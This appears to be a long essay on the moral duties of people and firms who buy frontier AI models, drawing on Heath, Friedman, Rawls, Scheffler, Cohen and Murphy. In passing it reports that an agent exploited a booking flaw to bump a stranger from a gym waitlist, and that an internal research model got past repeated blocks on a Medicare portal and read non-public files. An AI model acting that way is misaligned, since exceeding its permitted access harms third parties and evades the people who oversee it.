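# The division of moral labour and what buyers of frontier AI owe

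## The buyer's question and the argument for leaving safety to regulators

In a division of moral labour, institutions look after certain moral aims so that people and firms need not pursue those aims in each decision. Under food law, for example, people can buy bread without inspecting the bakery because an inspector does so. Some people apply the same idea to the question of whether someone who pays for a powerful AI model must care how safely its developer behaves. They hold that safety is the regulator's job, so a buyer who obeys the law may choose on price and quality alone. This report calls that claim the buyer's permission.

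Suppose a firm is choosing between two AI models, A and B, that would handle its customer service equally well. Model A would save the firm $200,000 a year, but its provider skips safety testing, and buying A instead of B would add $300,000 a year in expected harm to people outside the deal. (Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so $300,000 could be a certain loss of that amount or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $300 million.) No law forbids the purchase. May the firm buy A?

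The $200,000 would appear on an invoice, but nobody can measure the $300,000 in reality, and the best available figures for AI risk are opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with a panel of 272 members. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts read one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their ratings. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments add no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The paper describes such figures as summaries of expert belief, and they cover the whole world over five years. Using them to estimate what one firm's contract adds in one year would take a long chain of guesses. The invented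 figure is still useful because it lets us ask what the firm ought to do if it knew the harm, before we ask what it ought to do when it doesn't.

### Who sells and who buys

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer. Providers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the companies that develop frontier models and sell access to them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few providers, and a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. Many people therefore pay for a frontier model without seeing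 its provider's name.

Buyers are consumers, firms or government bodies. Consumers typically subscribe on the provider's terms. A firm may use a model internally, like the firm in the invented case, or build it into something it sells. A government body buys with public money and can write conditions into its tenders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes that outside auditors check providers' safety and security practices, lists government procurement and demand from business customers among the possible sources of pressure on providers. This pressure doesn't reach every developer equally. Some sell nothing to government agencies, and some, including Safe Superintelligence Inc., give little priority to outside customers of any kind.

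### What the price leaves out

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. A small, clear example came to light in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man asked his AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. The man had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not undo it, according to Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026). The ASD responded by advising people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review what they do. The stranger had no say in the man's choice of agent, and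 the agent's price did not cover the stranger's lost place.

Economists judge markets by Pareto efficiency, a state in which no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. They call it a market failure when a market falls short of that standard, for example because of an externality or hidden information.

The invented case is a market failure, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose the firm buys A. The outsiders could in principle offer it $250,000 a year to switch to B. The firm would give up its $200,000 saving and end up $50,000 ahead. The outsiders would escape $300,000 of expected harm and also end up $50,000 ahead. Since both sides could gain from the switch, buying A was inefficient. The bargain never happens, of course: the outsiders are scattered, most of them could not say who the others are, and none of them knows that the firm is choosing a model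 this week. (It would also be a bit much to ask people to pay for not being harmed, but the test of efficiency does not settle who should pay.)

Providers have reasons to keep what they know about their models to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a real firm might never learn that A's provider had skipped its tests. Providers also have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

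### The harms at issue

Most of the harms that matter here are worse than a lost gym class. One is misuse, in which people use a model to harm others. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to romance scammers and people posing as law firms (Insurance Journal, *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026). Agents may also act against their instructions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly contrary to what their users intended, and 25 of those cases combined overreach with some deception. The gravest possibility is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgment doesn't account for what agents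 did in 2026.

In one of those events, on 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model use the internet to research public spending on medicines. The model met repeated blocks at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way around them. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this account at a press conference on 24 September, adding that investigators did not believe the model had accessed any personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI had first told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, in an email to a public mailbox.

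No customer asked for that search. The gym member's agent harmed a stranger during the buyer's own use, whereas the Medicare breach came out of the provider's research. OpenAI's customers were connected to the breach only through the money they pay and the standards they do or don't demand. The $300,000 should include both kinds of harm, because an untested model may misbehave when used by either the firm that bought it or the company that built it.

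### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the buyer's permission goes like this:

1. Protecting outsiders from the harms of frontier AI is the job of institutions: legislatures, regulators, courts and standards bodies.
2. Those institutions do the job adequately.
3. Therefore a buyer who obeys the law may choose on price and quality alone.

The argument relies on an unstated premise that when someone else has a job and does it well, the rest of us need not do it too. That seems right in ordinary life. For example, a swimmer at a beach with a competent lifeguard may enjoy the water without scanning it for people in trouble.

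The argument is most attractive when good institutions are applied to the invented case. Suppose the law made A's provider pay for the harm its model does, and the provider passed the whole cost on to its customers. Model A would go from $200,000 cheaper than B to $100,000 more expensive. A firm that looked only at price would then make the right choice and buy B, without knowing anything about AI safety or being especially virtuous. The effects of real liability rules are less clear. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a provider and the firms that build on its product. In the model, liability raises safety spending directly, but it also cuts everyone's profits and so leaves less money to spend on safety. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the costs.

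Support for the first premise comes partly from philosophy. Joseph Heath's market-failures approach to business ethics lets market actors pursue their own interests so long as they do not create or exploit market failures. His critics Endörfer and Larue stress that he looks to regulation to remedy those failures. John Rawls treated justice as a task for a society's main institutions, which leaves people free to pursue their own ends within fair rules. Differences in who can act on AI risks also support the premise. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly all of 24 AI risks, yet gave them moderate responsibility at most for dealing with them. They gave the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues add that users, and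 the firms that deploy models, would step in too late or on too small a scale to prevent the most severe harms.

This is decent but imperfect evidence for the first premise. The experts put developers alongside public institutions at the top, so they did not treat safety as the regulator's job alone. They also gave users "moderate" responsibility, which is more than none. And the category of users fits an individual subscriber much better than a bank or a health ministry.

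### A condition that can fail

The second premise is an empirical claim that can be true in one decade or country and false in another. The swimmer is free to relax because a lifeguard is watching the water. The swimmer would not be free to relax if the lifeguard's chair were empty, even if a law required someone to sit in it from next summer.

A sensible reading of "adequately" is that institutions usually stop the harms to outsiders that cost less to prevent than to suffer. It cannot mean that they stop every harm, since that would require preventing nearly every activity. The invented case contains a gap because switching to B costs $200,000 and averts $300,000 of harm. A regulator who knew the figures would have acted, yet the purchase is lawful. One gap does not defeat the premise. Food inspectors miss some dirty bakeries, and shoppers do not start inspecting bakeries themselves as a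 result. It is harder to say how many gaps, or how large, would end the permission, and the three lines above do not settle that.

There are reasons to take the possibility of regulatory failure seriously. Aviation and medicines also expose the public to risks that only others can control. Saeri and colleagues observe that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help close the gap in such industries, while the comparable mechanisms for AI are "nascent or absent". The Australian government's inquiry into the Medicare breach, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concluded that market incentives favour building more capable systems quickly and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to disclose safety incidents by a deadline. By November,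 after the harm had occurred, the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Borders complicate the premise further. A model built in one country may cause harm in another, as the Medicare case illustrates. A buyer can therefore obey every law at home while the people at risk live under a government with little power over the provider.

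If the second premise fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Someone could defend the permission on other grounds, for example that buyers know too little to judge providers or that a single purchase changes nothing, though each of these would need its own defence.

### The residual duty

The opposing claim, the residual duty, is that buyers owe more than obedience to the law when regulation is absent or weak. The claim is appealing in the invented case because the firm gains $200,000 by exposing other people to $300,000 of expected harm, those people never agreed to it, and nobody else is protecting them. But "more than obedience" could mean quite different things, and an objection that defeats one version of the claim may not defeat another.

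In the bluntest version, the firm refuses to buy. It might refuse to deal only with A's provider or, more strictly, refuse all frontier AI until every provider tests its models properly. While B is on the market, the stricter refusal looks excessive because the firm would also give up the benefits of a tested model. It becomes worth considering when no provider is good enough.

Buying differently means still buying a system but taking safety into account when choosing one. Here the firm would pay the extra $200,000 for B. A buyer with more bargaining power could instead offer A's provider the contract on condition that it runs the tests or admits an outside auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write auditing requirements into their own purchasing, with especially strong ones for health and defence, but concedes that procurement rules, however strong, are unlikely to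 deal fully with the risks.

A buyer could also work for better rules, say by giving evidence in favour of mandatory testing or by pressing its trade association to stop lobbying against it. This addresses the second premise directly. If the effort succeeds, institutions will again be responsible for safety, and the buyer may return to comparing prices. In the meantime, the buyer can still choose model A, and the outsiders still bear their $300,000 of expected harm for every year without the new rules.

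## How the market-failures approach permits self-interested buying

By the standards of everyday morality, the firm choosing between models A and B shouldn't save itself $200,000 by exposing strangers to $300,000 of expected harm. Anyone who thinks the firm may do so therefore has to explain why looser rules apply in markets. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has spent some two decades working out an explanation. He starts from a theorem about how self-interested trade can produce efficient results. Because of this efficiency, he exempts market competitors from some everyday duties, but only as far as their conduct serves it.

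### When self-interest is efficient

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately proved what economists call the first welfare theorem. According to the theorem, when buyers in a perfectly competitive market get as much satisfaction as they can for their money and firms make as much profit as they can, the outcome is always Pareto efficient.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that some rearrangement of goods would make one person, Maria, better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, Maria's new basket must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one, because anybody who could have got something equally good for less would have done so and spent the change. The new baskets therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. That income is the value of what people owned at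 the start plus the profits of firms, which are already as large as they can be at these prices. So the economy cannot produce the new baskets, and the assumed improvement is impossible.

The argument depends on buyers as much as on sellers. It would fail at its first step if Maria didn't look for the best basket she could afford.

The theorem holds only under very unusual conditions, which Heath calls the Pareto conditions. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, name most of the important ones, and Heath adds the condition about information:

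- People can rank all their options, and their rankings are consistent.
- Neither side of a deal knows something relevant that the other doesn't.
- Nobody has market power, so no single buyer or seller can move the price.
- Finding a trading partner, bargaining and enforcing the deal cost nothing.
- A market exists for everything that people value.
- There are no externalities.

Some effects on third parties don't undermine the theorem. If the firm buys B, A's provider loses a contract and may have to lay people off. Economists call this a pecuniary externality because it reaches people through prices and lost sales, and Heath accepts such losses as part of competition. The $300,000 is different because it reaches outsiders without passing through any price. In the proof, people care only about their own baskets of goods, which don't include the harm from somebody else's AI model.

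Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A handful of providers sell it, they know much more about their models than buyers do, and members of the public cannot buy protection against a firm's choice of model.

### A limited exemption from everyday duties

Efficiency explains why society might want people to compete, but not why competitors may treat one another in ways that would be rude or worse elsewhere. Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) traces much of everyday morality to situations in which everyone suffers if each person does what suits them. For example, subway passengers are tempted to leave their newspapers on the seats when they get off, but they all dislike a littered carriage, so a rule against littering leaves them all better off.

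Society deliberately puts market competitors in this kind of trap. Two shops with unsold stock can each gain by undercutting the other, but when both do so, both earn less. Their customers gain, however, and so does everyone who relies on prices to judge how scarce things are. A shopkeeper who followed the golden rule toward rivals would never cut a price. Managers who agree with their rivals to charge the same price can even go to prison, as Rauterberg points out in *The Corporation's Place in Society* (2016).

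Buyers also compete with each other. Heath notes that when a product is scarce, some will pay above the going rate to secure it. He objects to buyers who band together to hold out for a lower price, because suppliers would take the low price as a sign that they were making too much of the product. His "adversarial ethic", a set of moral rules suited to contests, therefore covers both sides of the market. Kingston (2019), in *Bad Goods*, adds that buyers and sellers are partly opponents, even though both gain from a deal. A buyer may use a glut to demand a discount, or bluff about how much the product is worth to it. So the firm need not feel guilty about playing the providers of A and B off against each other.

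Competitors are still bound by morality in general. Heath describes what they get as "highly specific exemptions from particular moral obligations", and he compares their situation to sport. Athletes who train harder or take steroids force their rivals to do the same, but training produces a better spectacle with a tolerable burden on athletes, while steroids ruin people's health. Paprika manufacturers in Hungary similarly competed in a harmful way in 1994, by exploiting what their customers couldn't see. They ground up old paint, much of it containing lead, and mixed it into the spice to improve its colour. This caused an epidemic of lead poisoning, and officials had to take all the country's paprika off the shelves.

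A competitor can care only about profit, and not about efficiency, and still stay within the exemption, provided that its methods are consistent with the purpose of the market. According to Rauterberg, Heath's test is that a way of making money is permissible only if it would also be permissible under perfect competition. For the firm, the question is whether A would still be a bargain if every cost of A had a price.

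### What Heath's rules allow and forbid

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), a collection of his essays, Heath turned the Pareto conditions into a set of imperatives for firms. To protect people on the other side of a deal or outside it, firms should minimise negative externalities, reduce information asymmetries (gaps between what they and their customers know), and not behave opportunistically. To protect competition, they should compete only through price and quality, avoid erecting barriers to new rivals, and not take advantage of shareholders who are too scattered to supervise them. They should also not seek tariffs or similar protection, or oppose regulation that aims to correct market imperfections.

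The phrase "price and quality" could mislead because it also appears in the buyer's permission, whereas Heath uses it as a restriction. He means that firms may not compete in other ways, such as by shutting rivals out of the market, and he also imposes the duty about externalities.

Companies have long broken Heath's rule about regulation. Oil companies fought the ban on leaded petrol, and American carmakers fought mandatory seat belts. Heath considers this doubly unethical because the companies exploited market failures and then spent money to keep them in place. A firm buying frontier AI would also break the rule if it asked its trade association to oppose mandatory safety testing because the tests would make A more expensive, even if its own purchase had harmed nobody.

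Heath restated his theory in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023), and Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath’s Ethics for Capitalists*, summarise the new version. It contains three permissions. People in markets may follow their own interests in deciding how much to produce or purchase, what price to charge or pay, and whether to change the supply of a product, for example by producing it more efficiently. It also contains four obligations:

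- Avoid anti-competitive practices such as price fixing, and show restraint when holding market power.
- Avoid producing negative externalities, or at least minimise them.
- Avoid creating or exploiting information asymmetries.
- Avoid behaviour that makes it more expensive for people to make contracts, even if the behaviour is legal.

Lobbying is not among the four, and Mejia and Mass list relations between firms and the state among the subjects the book leaves aside. This omission is not evidence that Heath has changed his mind about lobbying.

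A defender of the buyer's permission might make a good deal of the words "how much to produce or purchase". Heath grants the three permissions without reservation, and choosing A is a decision to purchase one contract of A and none of B. But the same permission covers a manufacturer's decision about how much to produce, and nobody thinks that it cancels the manufacturer's duty about pollution. The permissions and the obligations have to apply together. A buyer may decide how much to buy by looking at its own interests, and this leaves open whether the purchase produces an externality that the buyer ought to avoid. (Mejia and Mass, who admire the book, concede that applying its rules isn't entirely straightforward.)

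Heath accepts something close to the buyer's permission only when the market works as its designers intended, with competition law, environmental law and similar protections in force. He thinks that following the rules is generally enough in those conditions, but he asks for restraint beyond the law when they aren't met. His theory therefore supports the conclusion of the regulators' argument only if the argument's second premise, that institutions do their job adequately, is true.

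### How Friedman differs

Someone who wants the permission without that condition would do better to appeal to the economist Milton Friedman. He held that the one social responsibility of business is to increase its profits within the rules of the game, which he described as "open and free competition, without deception or fraud". Endörfer and Larue read those rules as forbidding little more than dishonesty. On this view the firm may buy A, since the purchase is legal and the firm has lied to no one.

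Two arguments support this view. The law already forbids the most antisocial ways of competing, and a manager who spends extra on B is spending shareholders' money on a cause they may not share. Heath agrees with Friedman that profit-seeking usually benefits society, but denies that the law is precise enough to identify every case in which it doesn't. For example, a food company can advertise a product as "now fat free" even if it never contained fat, and a regulator would struggle to write a rule against every trick of that kind. Heath also argues that Friedman wrongly assumes that a market as close as possible to perfect competition must be as close as possible to perfect efficiency. Once one of the Pareto conditions fails, meeting the others more fully may not make the market more efficient.

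Heath's argument is stronger here. Businesses were allowed to pursue profit because everyone benefits from the competition, and that reason doesn't justify profits made by shifting costs onto others. Rauterberg goes further and calls it a naive illusion that managers owe nothing when a government leaves a market failure in place. Even Zeytoon-Nejad (2023), who argues in *Market, Ethics, and Morality* that markets can succeed without generous participants, expects those participants not to harm others.

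Friedman's point about shareholders also does not help many buyers. Consumers who pay for a subscription are spending their own money and owe no one profits, so they need a different argument to show that they may buy in their own interest.

Pouryousefi (2023), reviewing Heath's *Ethics for Capitalists* under the same title, describes Heath as steering between "anything goes" and "nothing goes". "Anything goes" is a little unfair to Friedman, who did forbid fraud. But he gives the firm no reason to hesitate over the harm from model A, which involves no fraud by the buyer.

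### The sums for models A and B

The table shows what the firm and the outsiders gain or lose by buying A rather than B, both when A's provider must pay for the harm and passes the charge on, and when it need not pay.

| The firm's choice | Firm | Outsiders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys A, with no charge for the harm | +$200,000 | −$300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Buys A, with a $300,000 charge paid to the outsiders | −$100,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |
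| Buys B | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Choosing A wastes $100,000 whether or not there is a charge. With the charge, the firm would bear that loss itself, so it picks B and nobody pays the charge. Without the charge, the firm picks A from the same motives. That purchase fails Heath's test because it is profitable only while a cost is missing from the price.

A is the efficient choice whenever the expected harm is smaller than the $200,000 saving. If the harm were $150,000, a firm that paid for all of it would still be $50,000 better off buying A. Endörfer and Larue make the same point about a polluted river, where the efficient amount of pollution may well be more than none. "Minimise negative externalities" therefore can't mean reducing them to zero at any price. The uncomfortable consequence is that if no law made anyone pay the $150,000, outsiders would bear the harm without compensation, and someone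 who cared only about efficiency would have no objection to the firm's choice of model.

The switch to B is also not a Pareto improvement, which would leave nobody worse off, because a firm that voluntarily gives up A loses $200,000. Rauterberg observes that even a law against fraud makes con artists worse off, which is why economists often use a looser standard called Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. A change meets that standard if the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The switch to B qualifies, since outsiders gain $300,000, more than the firm loses. But part of the attraction of Heath's theory is that efficiency is supposed to benefit everybody, and this firm doesn't benefit from its own restraint. Heath could answer, as he does about littering, that everyone gains when everyone follows the rule. That is a reason to want the rule, but a firm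 whose competitors all buy A still loses by following it.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain gives buying on price and quality a special status because it helps markets to allocate goods. On this argument, a firm that pays extra for B might do damage by distorting prices. Kingston illustrates the argument with a film lover who stays away from a screening so that strangers can have the seat. The cinema then underestimates demand for the film and is less likely to show it again. The argument works well for cinema seats, whose price covers the cost of providing them, but badly for A. A seller who pushes costs onto other people can charge a price that is, in Heath's words, "too low", and too many resources then flow into its product. Investors already get false information from the price of A, and a firm that chooses B does what it would have done if the price had been right.

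### Whether the rules apply to buyers

This section has so far used the firm to represent buyers in general, but Heath originally wrote about the professional duties of managers. Endörfer and Larue call it arbitrary to limit the theory to managers. They argue that even if no manager exploited market failures, markets would not tend toward efficiency if everyone else kept exploiting them. The theory must therefore cover every market participant.

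Heath seems to have moved in the same direction. According to Mejia and Mass, his 2023 book is meant to guide any economic actor in a capitalist system, and Pouryousefi quotes a line in which Heath makes business ethics the responsibility "of economic agents, and of firm managers in particular". It would be strange anyway for him to stop at managers, because his reasons for letting buyers follow their own interests in deciding how much to purchase also limit that exemption.

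Endörfer and Larue's argument shows that efficiency depends on how buyers behave, but sellers could still bear much of the responsibility for it. If A's provider had followed Heath's rules, it would have tested its model, and the firm could have compared prices without doing wrong. A separate duty on buyers matters when the seller has already broken the rules, or when the harm comes from what the buyer does with the product.

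The case for applying the rules is strongest for companies, because managers decide which AI model a company buys and even the original version of the theory covers managers. The rules apply to individual subscribers only if the theory extends beyond managers, and one of Heath's reasons for relying on managers doesn't apply to subscribers. He thinks managers are usually best placed to tell whether a strategy lowers costs or just moves them onto someone else, which isn't true of someone with a monthly chatbot subscription. A health ministry is already supposed to serve the public, so an exemption that lets people pursue private interests does little to justify self-interested buying by the ministry.

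### Producing the harm, exploiting it or standing near it

Heath forbids people to create market failures or to take advantage of them. Buyers can be subject to these rules, but it isn't obvious that paying for an AI model breaks either one.

Sometimes the buyer plainly helps to produce the harm. The man whose agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class had set the agent to work, much as a driver causes fumes by burning petrol that someone else refined. If the $300,000 in harm likewise comes from A's handling of the firm's customer service, the duty to minimise externalities applies to the firm directly. But the firm may be able to meet that duty by using A more carefully instead of buying B. Suppose that human review of A's actions would cost $50,000 a year and would cut the expected harm from $300,000 to $100,000. Buying A would then save $200,000, against $150,000 in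 review costs and remaining harm, so it would be $50,000 better than B overall.

A buyer's careful use doesn't prevent harm that comes from the provider's own activities, as when OpenAI's internal research model got into Australia's Medicare portal. The buyer doesn't produce that externality but may exploit it, and Heath's wording leaves some doubt about whether that is forbidden. As Mejia and Mass summarise his four obligations, the one about information forbids both creating and exploiting an asymmetry, while the one about externalities mentions only producing them. A buyer could argue that exploiting an externality is therefore permitted. This argument probably fails, because the general principle behind the list is that people should neither worsen a market failure nor take advantage of it.

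Kingston applies this principle to clothing brands, which buy from factories whose workers often know less than their employers about the dangers of the job. In Kingston's analysis, both the factory and the brand can profit from that ignorance. The brand can be criticised even though the supplier employs the workers, but Kingston follows Heath in allowing that competitive pressure may sometimes excuse it. By the same reasoning, a firm that buys AI can exploit a failure inside its supplier's business.

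Whether buying A counts as exploitation depends partly on why A is cheaper. Heath distinguishes reducing costs from moving them onto others. If A is $200,000 cheaper because its provider skipped the tests, the firm's saving is a share of what the provider gained by endangering people, and "exploit" is a fair word for it. If A is cheaper because its provider runs more efficient data centres, and skipping the tests hardly affected the price, the firm is profiting from good engineering and the charge of exploitation is weaker. The purchase would still be just as inefficient and fail Heath's test, because it would add $300,000 of expected harm and A would be a bad buy at a price that included that harm.

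Endörfer and Larue propose changing the theory so that it forbids people to contribute "directly or indirectly" to market failures that impose unjustifiable burdens, if they know or should know that they are doing so. Under that rule, a firm that knew about the $300,000 couldn't defend itself by saying that the provider had caused the harm.

Suppose instead that A's provider will endanger outsiders to the same extent whichever model the firm buys, so that the firm is associated with the harm but doesn't add to it. The firm then gains $200,000 by choosing A, and giving up that money would protect no one, so on grounds of efficiency it should buy A. Many people would still feel that there was something wrong with taking the discount, and they may be right, but they would need a principle against being associated with harm even when refusing wouldn't reduce it. Heath's theory doesn't supply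 one.

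## How Rawls's division of labour frees people to pursue their own ends

Heath argues that people in markets may pursue their own interests because competition can make an economy efficient. The American philosopher John Rawls defended a similar freedom on grounds of fairness. He thought that a society's main institutions could keep the distribution of wealth and opportunity fair, and that individuals couldn't do this by themselves, however scrupulous they were. If the institutions keep that distribution fair, someone can take a job, sell a house or choose a supplier without working out how the deal will affect the poorest people in the country.

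Rawls was writing about fair shares, so his argument may not cover the $300,000 of expected harm that model A adds, though a buyer of frontier AI may want to apply it to safety too.

### Why Rawls started with institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed two principles. One gives every citizen the same basic liberties. The other permits inequalities of wealth and position only if people have a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the inequalities do as much as possible for the worst-off (the difference principle). He meant both to apply to the "basic structure", a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken as one system, including the constitution, property law, markets and, in some form, the family. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a late restatement of the theory, Rawls deliberately leaves the boundary of the basic structure vague and gives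 two reasons for starting with that structure.

One reason is that these institutions deeply affect people's lives. In Rawls's picture, people enter a society at birth and leave it at death. Their prospects depend on their parents' class, their native talents and their luck with such things as illness and regional slumps, and institutions largely settle how much each of these matters. A serious illness can ruin a family in a country without public health insurance but cost it little in a country with a good scheme. Institutions also affect what people want. For example, a girl who has never seen anyone from her street go to university may not think of applying.

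Rawls's other reason is that fair deals can add up to unfair conditions. In a hypothetical valley of a hundred farming families, one or two sell their land to a neighbour each year, at a fair price and under no pressure. After sixty years, three families own nearly all the land. They employ most of the others and pay for the campaigns of both candidates for mayor. Nobody has cheated, yet a young labourer now bargains over wages on much worse terms than her grandparents did, and she has less say in local politics. The valley has lost background justice, the fair conditions that institutions must maintain for private agreements to remain fair.

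Rules for buyers and sellers can't restore fair background conditions. A farmer selling land can refuse to lie about its drainage, but she can't tell how her sale will combine with ninety others, most of which haven't happened yet. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls gives the example of wills. It would make no sense to require parents to adjust their bequests to the effect that everybody's bequests together will have on the next generation. A legislature can tax large estates and pay for schools, and parents can then leave their belongings to whomever they like.

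Rawls treats firms much as he treats parents. His principles apply to firms, universities and churches only indirectly, through laws that limit what they may do. A church, for instance, may not burn heretics, but it may expel them, and it doesn't have to apply the difference principle to its internal affairs. Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, concludes that a corporation isn't part of the basic structure and so isn't a subject of justice for Rawls. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State*, argue that the decline of Western welfare states is a reason to redraw the boundary of the basic structure to include some corporate institutions. If they are right, a firm's freedom depends partly on how much welfare the state still provides.

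### Two limits on the freedom

Hodgson (2020) says in *Why the Basic Structure?* that Rawls's focus on institutions implies that individuals can meet the demands of justice simply by obeying the rules. That sounds much like the buyer's permission. Rawls's own statement is more guarded. He writes that once a society has set up the division of labour, individuals and associations are free to "advance their (permissible) ends", "secure in the knowledge" that the regulations necessary for background justice "are in force" elsewhere in the social system. The version in *Political Liberalism*, as quoted by Ripstein (2004) in *The Division of Responsibility and the Law of Tort*, lacks "permissible" and has "necessary corrections" instead of regulations.

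The word "permissible" rules out some ends, however good the institutions are. Rawls's division of labour also limits people's ends, because it includes two kinds of principles. Some regulate the basic structure, and others apply directly to dealings between people, as the law of contract does. He warns that defects in either kind can cause the whole conception of justice to fail. So people within a just framework still have to follow the principles that apply to them directly. If the firm lied to A's provider to get a discount, it could not defend itself by pointing to the country's fair inheritance tax.

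"Secure in the knowledge" adds two conditions. The first is that the regulations are in force, since nobody can know that they are when they aren't. A bill before parliament doesn't count, and neither does a statute that no one enforces. The second is that the buyer has some grounds for believing the regulations are in force. Someone who has never wondered whether anybody checks frontier models might correctly assume that somebody does, but only by luck. The grounds can be simple, as they are for patients who rely on the licensing of doctors without reading the licensing rules.

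Rawls was describing what he called a well-ordered society, in which nearly everyone complies with the principles of justice, and he left relations between countries for separate treatment. His sentence therefore covers what people may do when the regulations are in force and leaves open what they may do otherwise. Elsewhere he gives them a natural duty to support just institutions and help create missing ones. A buyer in a country with no working AI regulator can't rely on Rawls's sentence, because the regulations it assumes aren't in force there.

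### Scheffler's plural values

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler also defends a division of moral labour, which is easily confused with Rawls's. Rawls's division rests on what institutions can do and individuals can't, while Scheffler's starts from a conflict between values. Cheng (2020), in *Elements of Equality*, a doctoral thesis on Rawls and his critics, explains that Scheffler recognises values of personal life, such as loyalty to friends and commitment to one's own projects, and values of political morality, such as justice and equality, and thinks that neither group derives from the other.

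A mother who spends Saturday at her son's football match could have helped at a food bank instead. In Scheffler's view, the match and the hunger both matter in their own right. A society can do justice to both by making institutions responsible for relieving poverty. In a review of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, Porter (2011) writes that this arrangement lets people honour the values of small-scale relationships without compromising their commitment to equality.

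Scheffler's reason for leaving distribution to institutions can hold even when Rawls's weakens. If software showed exactly how each private deal would affect the poor, individuals could do part of the institutions' job, and Rawls's reason would be weaker. But the football match would be no less important, so Scheffler's reason would still hold.

Scheffler offers some support to an individual subscriber who would rather spend her evenings with her children than study providers' safety records, but much less to the firm that saves $200,000 by choosing model A. In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, he insists that the division of moral labour is "not an apology for economic self-interest". The firm can't show that its saving is acceptable by replying that the money will help to pay for its shareholders' children and projects, because that is true of almost any money saved by any means.

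### Cohen's and Murphy's objections

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen asked why justice should guide the people who write tax laws but not the people who live under them. Suppose a surgeon earns $400,000 a year and could live comfortably on half of it. She says she will cut her hours if her taxes go up. The government leaves her taxes alone, because poor patients need the operations more than the treasury needs the money. This seems to satisfy the difference principle, since the surgeon's high income helps the worst-off.

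Cohen replied that the high income is necessary only because the surgeon makes it so. He compared people like her to a kidnapper, who can truthfully say that parents must pay a ransom to get their child back. He wanted citizens to share an "egalitarian ethos", a sense of justice that would influence their choices about work and pay. But as Cheng notes, he accepted that everyone may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent.

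Cheng illustrates the appeal of Cohen's position with political donations. Someone who thinks that rich parties drown out poorer citizens has a reason to support a legal limit on donations. That person also seems to have a reason not to donate to a party that is already too rich. Similarly, a firm that favours making AI providers pay for the harm they do, because strangers shouldn't bear it, seems to have a reason not to buy model A even before the law passes.

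Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, objects to Rawls's dualism, which Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, defines as the view that institutional design and personal conduct require fundamentally different kinds of principle. As a monist, Murphy thinks the same fundamental principles apply to both. He agrees that institutions are useful, because they reduce the burden that justice places on each person. A tax office can relieve poverty with far less effort than a million people each searching for someone to help. But Murphy doesn't think this convenience justifies separate principles for institutions and people.

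For Murphy, then, the buyer's permission would be something like a washing-up rota in a shared house. The rota saves everyone trouble, but the whole household shares the aim of having clean dishes. If the person on duty disappears, the others can't say the dishes have nothing to do with them. How much each of them must then wash is a separate question, and some philosophers are lenient about it. Thomas Nagel, for example, thinks people may decline to give voluntarily what they would willingly pay in tax.

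### What the replies establish

Scheffler replies to Cohen that we should judge the surgeon by the norms of personal life, which leave her considerable room for her own plans. Cheng is rightly unconvinced. If a taxpayer gives part of her after-tax income to relieve poverty, it would be odd to say that her gift has no bearing on how just her society is. Cohen also accepts that there are many values and that people have personal prerogatives, so Scheffler can't refute him just by pointing to them.

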